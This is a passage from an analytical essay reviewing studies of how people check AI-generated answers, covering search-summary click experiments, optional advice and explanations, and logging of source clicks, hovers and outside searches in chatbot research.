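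The Pew researchers later tried to adjust for this in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). They modelled 91,121 visits to results pages, allowing for each person's habits, the length of the search, whether it began with a question word and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. The differences remained. In the basic case, visits with a summary had about half the odds of a click on a result and 60 per cent higher odds of ending the session. For searches that began with a question word, the odds of ending the session were only about 20 per cent higher, so that gap was smallest among the searches most likely to produce a summary. The researchers make no causal claim, and they couldn't adjust for how much a person wanted to know.

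Google rejected Pew's findings. Search Engine Journal's *Validity Of Pew Research On Google AI Search Results Challenged* quotes Google's statement that the study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that didn't represent search traffic. The article adds that Pew identified the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, when Google might have shown something different. This criticism is fair, but misclassifying searches would usually make those with and without a summary look more alike, so the real difference may be larger than the one Pew found.

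Another objection in the article is that Pew's searches are a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions that Google handles each month. This matters much less, because a sample's precision depends mainly on its own size. The small number of people is a better reason for caution, since searches by the same person tend to be alike.

In August 2025, Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* described total clicks from search to websites as "relatively stable year-over-year". This could be true even if AI summaries reduce clicks per search, because the total also depends on how many searches people make.

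### Experiments with AI answers in search

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, have since run a randomised experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a Chrome extension for two weeks. Google worked as usual for 396 of them. For another 374, the extension hid any AI Overview and moved the other results up. The rest used Google's conversational AI Mode, but too many of them dropped out for a fair comparison.

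The extension recorded when an overview would have appeared, even if the participant never saw it, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kinds of searches with and without overviews. A researcher using a loan board can similarly mark when the advice would have appeared.

| Average per search | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks to other websites, searches that triggered an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
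| Searches without such a click, among those that triggered an overview | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to other websites, searches that did not trigger an overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Overviews reduced clicks by 38 per cent on the searches where they appeared. On the other searches, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups behaved much alike, so different habits probably don't explain the reduction.

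The experiment also gives some idea of how much a comparison like Pew's is distorted by differences between searches that trigger overviews and searches that don't. Among people using Google as usual, searches with an overview produced 40 per cent fewer clicks than searches without one (0.38 against 0.63). The randomised comparison gives 38 per cent. Without the overviews, people in this sample at least would have clicked almost as often on the searches that triggered them as on the others. Pew's difference of 8 against 15 per cent may therefore be close to a causal effect, although its design couldn't establish that. The samples do differ, though, and overviews appeared on about 42 per cent of searches in early 2026, compared with 18 per cent in Pew's data.

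The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. Showing an overview there reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, but showing one lower down made almost no difference (0.69 and 0.68). Position may not be the cause, because Google decides where to put each overview and may put the most complete answers at the top.

Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren’t Lower Quality* reports that when the researchers later swapped the groups, clicks fell among people who started seeing overviews and rose among those who stopped. In the revised paper, still a working draft, the fall in clicks is 39.8 per cent and comes mainly from searches for information rather than for a particular website or a purchase.

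In Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, Google's head of search defends the loss of clicks by saying that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone opens a page, takes a quick fact and leaves. If so, the extra visits made without overviews should have been shorter or more likely to end in a return to Google. But Agarwal and Sen found no difference in bounce rates or in time spent on the websites.

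A short visit can still be useful for verification. Someone who opens a page, sees that a dose matches the one in the summary and leaves after eight seconds has checked the dose. A visit this short may be of little use to publishers, but it could expose an error.

Reid also says that AI leads people to search more. The experiment found no significant change, but the estimate is imprecise. People without overviews made about five fewer searches in two weeks than the 98 in the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 22 fewer to 12 more. On the affected searches, extra searching didn't make up for the lost clicks, since people who saw overviews clicked on about 16 results in two weeks, compared with about 24 for people who didn't.

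The experiment is good evidence that a summary can make people open fewer sources. It can't show whether they were wrong to do so, because the researchers didn't record whether the overviews were accurate or how serious a mistake would have been. Participants were about equally satisfied with Google with and without overviews, but people may be satisfied with a false answer if they never find out it's false.

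At *The Washington Post*, AI answers changed where people looked more than whether they kept looking. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the newspaper's website in October and November 2024. Some saw the usual list of articles, and others saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. With the AI answer:

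- the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower
- the share followed by browsing elsewhere on the site was 5 points lower
- the share followed by a click on a cited article was 14 points higher
- the share followed by another search, without an article click, was 11 points higher

About 21 per cent of searches ended the session in both groups. Most of the clicks missing from ordinary results had moved to the cited articles and to further searches, so counting only clicks on ordinary results would have wrongly suggested severe truncation. Readers opened 18 per cent fewer articles per search but searched 29 per cent more often, so they opened 6 per cent more articles overall.

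*Post* readers followed citations much more often than the people in Pew's data. This may be partly because newspaper readers probably want to read articles, while many people on Google want a fact, and partly because the *Post*'s answers cited articles from the site that readers were already on. Lee and colleagues point out that a click may mean that a reader wants more detail, wants to verify the answer or needs to fill a gap in it. A further search may also mean that the answer raised a new question. The experiment therefore shows that AI answers don't necessarily end a search, but it doesn't show that readers checked what the answers said.

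### Recommendations that increase look-ups

Some recommendations lead people to look up more about what the system suggests. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a six-month field experiment with more than 1,000 users of MovieLens, a website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. For each user, the researchers randomly divided the 750 films the system ranked highest into three groups. The site could recommend films from the first group. The researchers surveyed users about films from the second group but didn't let the site recommend them, and they did neither with the third.

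Users opened the details page of about 1.2 per cent of the films that the site neither recommended nor asked about. Recommending a film raised this by 4.5 percentage points, to nearly five times the original rate. Asking about a film in a survey had no effect, so drawing attention to a film doesn't by itself explain the increase. Users also became more certain about the quality of recommended films they had been unsure about, especially if they had visited the details page.

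The stopping rule can explain this as well as truncation. A user with thousands of films to choose from gains little from reading about a random one, because they will almost certainly not watch it. A recommendation makes the film a serious candidate, so its details are more likely to affect what the user watches. Aridor and colleagues add that recommending a film makes its details easier to reach. On the loan board, both applicants are serious candidates from the start and their cells are equally easy to open, so a recommendation mainly reduces the doubt that made the cells worth opening. Advice is probably more likely to increase search when it introduces an option than when it helps people choose between options they are already considering.

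The result also fits one of the patterns of truncation. Aridor and colleagues randomised films, not users, so they could show that people looked up recommended films more often than comparable ones, but not that people looked up more films in total. If each extra visit to a recommended film's page replaced a visit to another film's page, users were narrowing their search like the loan participant who opens only A's cells. To find out, researchers would need to switch recommendations on for some users and off for others, and count every film each user looked up.

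## When users must open the advice or its explanation

In most of the experiments described so far, people could see the advice but had to open the evidence. In other studies, people see the AI's answer only if they ask for it, or they see the answer but must open the explanation. The logs look much like those from an information board, but opening the advice or its explanation has a different meaning from opening a piece of evidence.

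Opening a closed recommendation on the loan board shows that Nadia wants help with the decision, and opening a closed explanation shows that she is interested in why the AI prefers A. Neither action is verification, because both the recommendation and the explanation come from the AI. Links to sources in a chatbot's answer are different, since they can lead to independent evidence. An explanation can still help to expose a mistake. If the AI writes that A has never defaulted but A's payment history shows a default, Nadia can notice the contradiction, but only if she has opened the payment history.

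### Food myths and a hidden answer from ChatGPT

Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Buck to AI*, asked 810 volunteers from 69 countries to judge whether ten statements about food were facts or myths. One of the myths was that pregnant women should eat for two. Participants could answer at once or click to see ChatGPT's decision, and could then click again for a short explanation. ChatGPT's decision was wrong for four of the ten statements, and the instructions included a warning that the AI might not always be accurate.

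ChatGPT had misjudged only three of the 30 statements in the pool. To get more errors, the researchers reversed six of its correct decisions and asked it for arguments that people would use to support the false answers. Participants who opened one of these explanations therefore read an argument for the wrong answer.

The researchers logged whether participants opened the decision, whether they opened the explanation, and how long they took to answer after opening the explanation. On average, participants opened the decision for 30 per cent of the statements and the explanation for 23 per cent, so about three-quarters of the times they opened the decision, they also opened the explanation. After opening the explanation, they took 14 seconds on average to answer. This is an upper limit on reading time, because it includes any time they spent thinking about the statement or looking away.

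Participants also completed a questionnaire that measured vigilance (searching thoroughly before choosing) and buck-passing (preferring to leave decisions to others). High scorers on buck-passing opened ChatGPT's decision for 33 per cent of the statements, compared with 25 per cent for low scorers. This link weakened (p = 0.06) when the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI. Vigilance had no clear link with opening either item.

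Vigilance and buck-passing both predicted how long people took after opening an explanation. Each extra point on the 12-point vigilance scale was associated with about half a second more, and each extra point of buck-passing with 0.4 seconds less. Someone one standard deviation above average on either scale would differ from the average by only about 1.2 seconds. The log also can't show whether vigilant people used the extra time to test the explanation against what they knew or just read more slowly.

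The results for accuracy are harder to interpret:

| Share of correct answers | Opened ChatGPT's decision | Did not open it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT was right | 90% | 84% |
| ChatGPT was wrong | 23% | 57% |

People who saw good advice scored six percentage points higher than those who didn't, and people who saw bad advice scored 34 points lower, but these differences probably also reflect who chose to open the decision and when. People who rated their knowledge of nutrition above average opened it less often, and most people are probably more likely to ask about a statement when they are unsure of the answer. Without help, the people who opened the decision would probably have scored below 84 per cent on the statements with good advice and below 57 per cent on those with bad advice. The table would then understate the benefit of good advice and overstate the harm of bad advice. The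 experiment can't show by how much, because it had no group without AI and no group that saw the decision automatically.

### Asking for a verdict and asking for a similarity score

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) compared requested advice with advice that appeared automatically. Participants decided whether the two photographs in each pair showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model, which was right for 92.5 per cent of the pairs.

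In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs each. For half of the pairs, the model's verdict of "match" or "mismatch" appeared with the photographs. For the other half, participants had to press a key to see it, which they did 26.5 per cent of the time. They agreed with the verdict more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the verdict, and the optional item was the model's similarity score for the two faces. The score appeared automatically for half of the pairs and on request for the rest. People requested it 12.6 per cent of the time. When they did, they followed the verdict less often than when they didn't request it or when it appeared automatically.

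The model bases its verdict on the similarity score, and a score above 60 per cent counts as a match. The score therefore shows how close the call was, but the independent evidence was in the photographs, which stayed in view. Participants asked for the score on 19.9 per cent of pairs with a wrong verdict and 12 per cent of pairs with a correct one, so some had probably already noticed a problem in the photographs.

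Kokje and colleagues suggest that people ask for a verdict when they can't decide and for a score when they doubt the verdict. This would explain both results without assuming that asking changes how people use advice. Undecided people would rely on the verdict whether or not they had to ask for it, and doubters would tend to reject it. But the pattern may not hold for other kinds of explanation. According to Kokje and colleagues, Papenkordt found in 2024 that people who requested explanations of an AI's object classifications followed its advice more.

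Neither experiment found a significant difference in overall accuracy between the automatic and on-request conditions. The abstract nevertheless concludes that offering similarity scores on request reduced overreliance. That conclusion depends on the trials in which people chose to ask for a score, and even then they were not significantly more accurate when the verdict was wrong. With only three wrong verdicts in every 40 pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

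### Why whole conditions must be compared

People who open advice differ from people who don't, or are at least in a different state of mind when they open it. Because of this selection problem, compliance among openers can't be compared directly with compliance when everyone has to see the advice.

Suppose 200 people choose between applicants A and B, and the AI wrongly recommends A. The researcher randomly assigns 100 people to see the advice automatically and 100 to see it only on request. In each group, 40 people are unsure and 60 are confident. Unsure people choose A 80 per cent of the time if they see the advice. Confident people choose A 30 per cent of the time if they see it and 10 per cent if they don't. In the on-request group, all the unsure people ask for the advice and none of the confident people do.

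| People who wrongly choose A | Advice shown automatically | Advice on request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsure people | 32 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Confident people | 18 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Everyone who saw the advice | 50 of 100 (50%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Whole condition | 50 of 100 (50%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Comparing the whole conditions correctly shows that making people ask for the advice prevented 12 errors, because confident people never saw it. A researcher who compared only the people who saw the advice would find 80 per cent compliance on request and 50 per cent with automatic display, and might wrongly conclude that asking for advice makes people more gullible. In fact, unsure people behave identically in both conditions. Random assignment made the two groups of 100 alike, but the 40 people who asked for advice differed from the 100 who had no choice.

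The researcher also has to include the trials with correct advice. Suppose that when the AI is right, 93 of 100 people choose correctly with automatic display and 90 with advice on request, because a few confident people miss helpful advice. Showing advice only on request then adds 12 correct answers per 100 when the AI is wrong and loses three when it is right, so automatic display is better overall if the AI is right more than 80 per cent of the time. In the first face-matching experiment, people did slightly better with automatic display when the verdict was right and somewhat better with requests when it was wrong, though the second difference was not significant.

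Testing the same people in both conditions, as Kokje and colleagues did, doesn't solve the selection problem, because a participant's doubt about a particular pair of photographs can affect both whether she requests help and how she answers.

A third face-matching experiment shows how much the choice of trials can matter. The 86 participants judged some pairs with the verdict visible from the start. They judged other pairs before seeing the verdict, which appeared only if it contradicted their answer. They could then change that answer. The pairs on which the verdict appeared were therefore a selected group, even though participants did not choose whether to open it.

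When the model's verdict was wrong, people were more accurate across all pairs with automatic display than with the delayed verdict, which appeared only if their first answer disagreed with the model's. The result reverses if the analysis leaves out the pairs on which no verdict appeared. With automatic display, people accepted a wrong verdict on 2.1 per cent of all pairs. With the delayed verdict, they did so on only 0.9 per cent, but on another 1.9 per cent their first answer already matched the model's wrong verdict, so nothing prompted them to reconsider, and they ended up with the model's mistake on 2.8 per cent of pairs in total.

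Researchers can learn more about people who want advice by recording requests separately from what people see. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants make a forecast and can then try to reveal an AI's recommendation by entering a code before a time limit. If they fail, the recommendation stays hidden, so researchers can use the log to distinguish those who wanted advice from those who got it. People who enter the code in time may still differ from those who don't, for example in how hard they try. Granting requests at random would avoid this problem. Comparing requesters who got the advice with those who didn't would then show how it affected people who wanted it.

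### Money and requests for advice

Comparing whole conditions also shows whether incentives change how often people ask for advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked Americans six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer, and some could ask for the AI's answer first. Some participants, chosen at random, gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

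In the first experiment with stakes, people asked for advice on an average of 5.44 of the six questions when no money was at stake and 4.93 when it was. In the next experiment, where a reminder of the stakes accompanied every question, the averages were 5.27 and 4.53. Both reductions are statistically significant, but people with money at stake in the second experiment still asked for advice on about three-quarters of the questions.

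Among people who could ask the AI, stakes raised the share of correct answers from 10 to 17 per cent in the first of these experiments and from 11 to 16 per cent in the second. Some of the gain could have come from people asking less often, since the advice was almost always wrong. But in a further experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, stakes still raised the share from 7 to 14 per cent, so people must have improved by rejecting more of the advice they saw. A count of requests does not include these rejections, so it is an incomplete measure of reliance even when the comparison is fair.

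Fewer requests are also not evidence that people verified more. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for answers elsewhere, so those who asked less may have searched the web, thought harder or declined to answer.

People also ask for advice they don't seem to need. In *Is it auto or manual?*, participants judged moving dots and could ask an algorithm for a recommendation. When the algorithm's accuracy was 80 per cent instead of 70, they asked for it more often on the easy trials, although they could get about 95 per cent of those right alone. A high rate of requests may therefore reflect the AI's reputation more than people's doubts about their own answers.

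### Skipping the reasons for a loan prediction

People may also leave an explanation closed because they would rather not know what it contains. Chan (2026) tested this in *Preference for Explainable AI*, with participants who acted as loan officers and made decisions about real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. An AI rated one of two borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating. About 80 per cent opened the rating and about 45 per cent opened the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which summarises a 2025 version of the paper.

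Chan randomly assigned participants either a bonus that depended on whether the borrowers repaid or one that didn't. Altiorem's summary, *Preference for explainable AI*, gives the amounts as $1.00 on repayment or a fixed 50 cents. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to open the prediction but less likely to open the explanation. Altiorem reports that they skipped explanations 8.8 percentage points more often, and the Harvard summary reports an increase of about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to fairness.

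Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. Some explanations revealed that the AI had penalised non-White or female borrowers, and participants who learned this were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it was more profitable. Someone who left the explanation closed could follow the AI without facing that conflict.

According to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), one version replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone numbers were odd or even. The difference between the two payment groups almost vanished in that version, which is good evidence for Chan's interpretation. It counts against the simpler explanation that people who are paid for results care about predictions and not about reasons, because they should then have skipped these explanations more often too.

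More than half of the participants who had the choice left the explanation closed, and the repayment bonus accounts for only nine or ten percentage points of that share. Many of the others may have been uninterested or in a hurry rather than avoiding bad news. The log doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so Chan could detect wilful ignorance only by comparing randomly assigned groups.

Having money at stake made people more likely to open the AI's prediction in the loan experiment but less likely to ask for advice in the film experiments. This may be because the film participants could decline to answer without losing anything, whereas the loan officers had to make a decision and probably had little other information about who would repay.

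People may also leave an explanation closed because they don't realise how it could help. In a second experiment, as the Harvard Business School AI Institute describes it, participants considered a loan that an AI had labelled high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the label, the label was probably too harsh. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6 per cent. It rose only when the researchers guided participants through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7 per cent.

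In that task, the explanation could help people verify the prediction only if they also knew a fact from outside the AI. The explanation showed that the AI had counted the gap against the borrower, and people who knew about the certificate could see that this was a mistake. For people who didn't know about it, the explanation might even make the label more convincing.

People may open an explanation out of curiosity, without intending to use it. *Value of AI Explanations*, the registration of another experiment on predicting loan defaults, describes a way to separate curiosity from usefulness. Participants bid for a one-line explanation of a high-risk label. Some see it before they make their final prediction, and others see it only after their prediction is locked. An explanation seen after that point can't improve the prediction, so bids for it measure only curiosity. If people bid more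 when the explanation comes before the final prediction, the difference shows how much they value it as an aid to the decision.

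## Source clicks and web searches in studies of chatbots

On an information board, the researcher decides what information is available and knows which cell would reveal the AI's error. People who use chatbots can check an answer against the whole web, so researchers can't count the available items or calculate coverage. A wrong answer also rarely has a single diagnostic item, because many pages may contain the fact that contradicts it. If someone didn't open a particular page, that is weak evidence that they didn't know the fact, since they may have found it elsewhere.

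Suppose a chatbot tells Grace that the Sydney Opera House opened in 1975 and links to a source that gives the right year, 1973. Grace could click the link and read the page. She could also see the year in a preview when she rests the pointer on the link, read it on a search results page, look it up on her phone, or remember it. She would catch the error in every case, but a log of source clicks would record only the first case.

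### What each kind of record misses

Researchers use several kinds of record, which differ mainly in how far they can follow someone who leaves the chatbot.

| What the researcher logs | What it can show | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks on the chatbot's source links | Which sources the person opened, and when | Text read in a preview, and searches that don't start from a link |
| Hovers over source links | That a preview was on the screen, and for how long | Whether the person read it or just left the pointer there |
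| Clicks on a search button beside the chatbot | That the person started a search | What they found, and searches they started in other ways |
| Addresses of visited pages | Which pages the person visited, and in what order | What they read or did on each page |
| Page contents, typed searches and scrolling | What text was available, including text on the results page | Which of that text they read |

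None of these records includes what people already know or what they look up on a second device. Researchers can deal with prior knowledge more easily, by choosing questions that few people can answer or by asking for an answer before the advice appears.

The last row of the table requires a browser extension that saves what is on the page. *SearchLog* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Chrome, Edge and other browsers built on the same software. It records clicks, scrolling, typed words, searches, the text under the pointer and when people switch tabs or windows. It also saves a copy of each Google or Bing results page, with the order of the results and any AI summary. He, Xia and colleagues built it because people can read an answer on the results page and leave without opening a website, so a log of searches, clicks and addresses would miss what they learned.

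With this extension, a researcher could see that the year 1973 was on Grace's results page, but not whether she read it. The extension doesn't yet record conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, so the researcher would need a separate log for those. It may also stop extracting results correctly when Google or Bing changes its layout, so it comes with a test run to do before each study. He and colleagues designed it for laboratory sessions that a researcher starts and stops, because a log of everything someone types can contain very private information. A laboratory also makes it easier to keep phones out of reach.

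Another approach is to give readers checking tools and log which ones they use. Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, did this with 22 participants, putting an automatic checker, a chatbot, a data table and a chart builder in a panel beside a news article. Some participants started with the AI and confirmed its verdict by hand, some checked by hand first and then used the AI, and some used both in parallel. The method works because each article's claims rest on a known dataset, so the researchers again know where the evidence is.

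### Who clicks on sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, logged source clicks in an experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from Theta, a fictional chatbot whose answers the researchers had prepared in advance. Half the answers were wrong, half came with an explanation and half came with links to three sources, and each participant saw every combination once. The researchers told participants they could click the links but asked them not to search the web.

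Each participant saw sources in four tasks, for 1,232 instances in total. The researchers counted an instance as a click if the participant opened at least one of the three sources.

| Tasks in which the participant clicked | Participants | Instances with a click |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 189 | 0 |
| One | 33 | 33 |
| Two | 18 | 36 |
| Three | 23 | 69 |
| All four | 45 | 180 |
| Total | 308 | 318 |

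The average click rate was 25.8 per cent, but few participants were close to it. About three-fifths never clicked, and the 45 people who clicked every time accounted for 57 per cent of the instances with a click.

Participants also clicked about as often when Theta was right (26.6 per cent of instances) as when it was wrong (25 per cent), so they don't seem to have focused their clicks on the answers that needed checking. They clicked slightly less often when the answer came with an explanation, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086).

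People who clicked were more accurate, especially when Theta was wrong:

| Share of correct answers | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources offered, participant clicked | 81.7% | 37.0% |
| Sources offered, participant didn't click | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| No sources offered | 72.7% | 19.5% |

Kim and colleagues randomised whether sources appeared, whether an explanation appeared and whether Theta was right, but not whether participants clicked. The fair comparison is therefore between all instances with sources, clicked or not, and all instances without them. Offering sources raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points when Theta was right (from 72.7 to 76.6 per cent) and by about 8 points when it was wrong (from 19.5 to 27.4 per cent). The differences between clicking and not clicking are larger, at 7 and 13 points, but as in the prescribing experiment, they may partly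 reflect who chose to check.

Clicks alone do not easily explain the 8-point gain. Participants clicked in a quarter of the instances in which Theta was wrong and offered sources. If the links helped only people who clicked, the links would have had to raise accuracy by about 32 points in the instances with a click to produce an average gain of 8. Participants got 37 per cent of those instances right, so this would mean they would have got about 5 per cent right without sources, far below the average of 19.5. Some may have looked up the sources in another window, which the click log would have missed. Chance could also explain the discrepancy, because the 8-point gain is uncertain by about five points in either direction.

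When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked on a source still gave the wrong answer 63 per cent of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The medical students who opened the right drug entry and still prescribed the dangerous medicine had a similar problem. In this experiment, a participant might also have opened only one of the three sources, and not the one with the answer. The questions were also hard, since the researchers chose ones that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly.

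People can also notice an error without opening anything. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. Participants agreed with the wrong answer 69.7 per cent of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3 per cent when it didn't. The researchers had not planted these contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference.

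Clicks were much more common in Kim and colleagues' earlier, smaller study, in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. They checked sources in 30 of the 47 instances (63.8 per cent) in which ChatGPT provided any. Kim and colleagues point out that thinking aloud in front of a researcher may have made participants more careful. But ChatGPT usually gave sources only when participants asked for them, and people who ask for a source are more likely to open it. The gap between 63.8 and 25.8 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much thinking aloud changes behaviour.

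### Why hovers and clicks need separate counts

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded hovers and clicks on the references in the mid-2025 versions of nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Twelve undergraduates used all nine chatbots and judged how accurate each answer was. The researchers gave no instructions about the references, so the students decided for themselves whether to look at them.

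On every platform, hover and click rates stayed below 25 per cent, and students hovered more often than they clicked. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 per cent for hovers and 12 per cent for clicks. Students' satisfaction was mostly above four out of five. A sample of 12 students is too small to rank the nine chatbots reliably, but the low rates fit Theta's 25.8 per cent and Pew's finding that people rarely click on links inside Google's AI summaries.

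Ouyang and Narechania treat hovers as light inspection and clicks as deep verification. This is a reasonable rough guide, but how much a hover reveals depends on the preview. If Grace's preview contains the sentence with the year 1973, she can spot the error just by hovering. If it contains only the name of a website, she learns where the claim is supposed to come from but not whether it's true. Two of the nine chatbots showed nothing on hover, so a low hover rate on those platforms wouldn't measure interest in the sources. Phones and tablets usually don't support hovering.

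Adding hovers and clicks would count some checks twice, because the pointer has to reach a link before the person can click it. Counting only clicks can also lead to the wrong conclusion about a change in design. Suppose a chatbot adds the relevant sentence from each source to its previews, and clicks then fall from 12 to 6 per cent while hovers rise from 22 to 35 per cent. A researcher who logged only clicks would report that checking had halved, when people may have been checking more often and with less effort. The rise in hovers wouldn't prove this, because some hovers may be accidental crossings like those on an information board.

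The click rate also depends on whether the researcher divides clicks by answers or by references. ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer and DeepSeek gave 2.1. Someone who opened one reference in every answer would have a click rate of 100 per cent per answer on both platforms, but the rate per reference would be about 11 per cent on ChatGPT and 48 per cent on DeepSeek. Ouyang and Narechania don't specify which rate they used when they describe their method, so it isn't clear how much of the difference between platforms comes from the number of references.

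### Checking outside the logged interface

In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave each of them three right answers and three wrong ones. They could ask the chatbot more questions, press a web search button or use any other website. A Chrome extension they installed recorded the address of each page they visited during the task, but not what they read or did there. If someone opened ChatGPT, for example, the log showed the visit but not the question or the reply.

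In a pilot study, the search button opened DuckDuckGo Lite, which the researchers chose because it doesn't show AI summaries. Participants abandoned it for Google. The researchers then changed the button to open Google's "web" tab, which also leaves out the summary, though participants could still switch to a page that had one.

The pilot is an example of leakage, which is checking that happens outside the part of the interface the researcher logs. A study that recorded only presses of the search button would have counted people who went to Google on their own as not searching. Source clicks would have been an even worse measure in the main experiment, because the links the chatbot gave with its answers accounted for only 1 per cent of visits to pages other than AI tools.

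Besides making checking look rare, leakage can make two groups appear to differ in how often they check when they don't. Suppose a researcher gives 100 people a chatbot with source links and another 100 the same chatbot without links, and 50 people in each group check the answer. In the first group, 30 click a link and 20 search elsewhere. In the second, all 50 search elsewhere. A log of the chatbot's interface would record 30 checks in the first group and none in the second. The researcher might conclude that links encourage checking, although they only changed where people checked.

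The extension reduced leakage but didn't eliminate it. Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have answered the survey in a separate browser window to avoid being tracked. Participants could also delete addresses from the log before submitting it, and the extension couldn't record what they did on a phone. Most people who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install an extension. Those who stayed may be less concerned about privacy than most people, or more comfortable with technology, and knowing that the extension was recording their visits may have made them check more.

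Researchers could ask participants after each question whether they had looked anywhere else. Yazan and colleagues decided against this because it would have made the survey more tiring and people might not have admitted it. A single question at the end would be less tiring and could at least show whether many participants had done so. Researchers can also offer the search engine people already use, as this team did after the pilot, or record when the browser window loses focus. The surest protection is to ask about invented facts, such as the loan applicants' finances, which participants can't look up, but then the study no longer covers searching the open web.

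### Warm chatbots and people who always check

Whether people checked in this experiment depended mostly on the person rather than the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for all six questions and 63 never visited any. Theta's users also tended towards the extremes, although far more of them never clicked. In Yazan and colleagues' statistical model of whether people visited an ordinary website, about 90 per cent of the unexplained variation lay between people and almost none between questions. In the prescribing experiment, viewing time varied mostly between scenarios for the same student, at least when students opened something. Checking at all may be largely a habit, while the time people spend looking depends more on the case.

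The study probably makes people who don't check the chatbot's answers look rarer than they are, because the researchers removed participants who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, as well as those who gave nearly identical ratings throughout and consulted nothing. Exclusions in information board studies carry the same risk.

Yazan and colleagues found that participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other websites and more likely to ask more questions of the chatbot they were supposed to be checking. They conclude that existing trust drives the decision to verify. However, they measured trust after the task, and half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Someone who checked all six answers and found three errors would probably report less trust at the end than someone who checked nothing. Checking could therefore have lowered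 trust, which would explain at least part of the link.

Knowledge of chatbots had no clear effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers, but people who knew terms such as "token" and "hallucination" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. They may have been better at judging what they found. People were also more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they visited them about as often when it was right as when it was wrong.

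The researchers also tested whether a friendly style makes people rely on a chatbot more. They randomly gave participants a neutral chatbot or a warm one that presented the same facts with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". Warmth had no significant effect on whether people asked the chatbot more questions or visited other pages. But when the chatbot's answer was wrong, people with the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with it (p = 0.03). If this effect is real, a log of visits would not have shown it, because the two groups seemed to check about equally often but differed in their conclusions.

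The evidence that warmth increased agreement specifically with wrong answers is weaker than Yazan and colleagues suggest. People with the warm chatbot also had nearly twice the odds of agreeing with right answers (p = 0.057). That effect is almost the same size as the one for wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong. For all answers together, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.077). The neutral chatbot also scored fairly high on warmth, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 5.7 for the warm one, so the experiment compared two chatbots that people found friendly.

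### Why checking helps in some studies and not in others

Clicking on sources was associated with better answers in the Theta experiment, but checking had almost no relationship with accuracy in Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), *Blending Queries and Conversations*. Twenty-two people answered four yes-or-no health questions each, using a page with a web search on one side and a chatbot on the other. They thought aloud, and the researchers used recordings and transcripts to identify when participants verified what they had found. Over the 88 sessions, the correlation between using at least one verification tactic and answering correctly was 0.03. Even if the sessions were independent, the uncertainty range would be roughly −0.2 to 0.2, so verification could still have a modest benefit or do modest harm.

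Checking can't help much if the sources are wrong or misleading. The sources in the Theta experiment mostly gave the right answer, and nobody had to find them. The health questions were harder to look up:

| Question | Used both search and chatbot | Right before searching | Right after searching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do sealants prevent decay in permanent teeth? | 36% | 77% | 100% |
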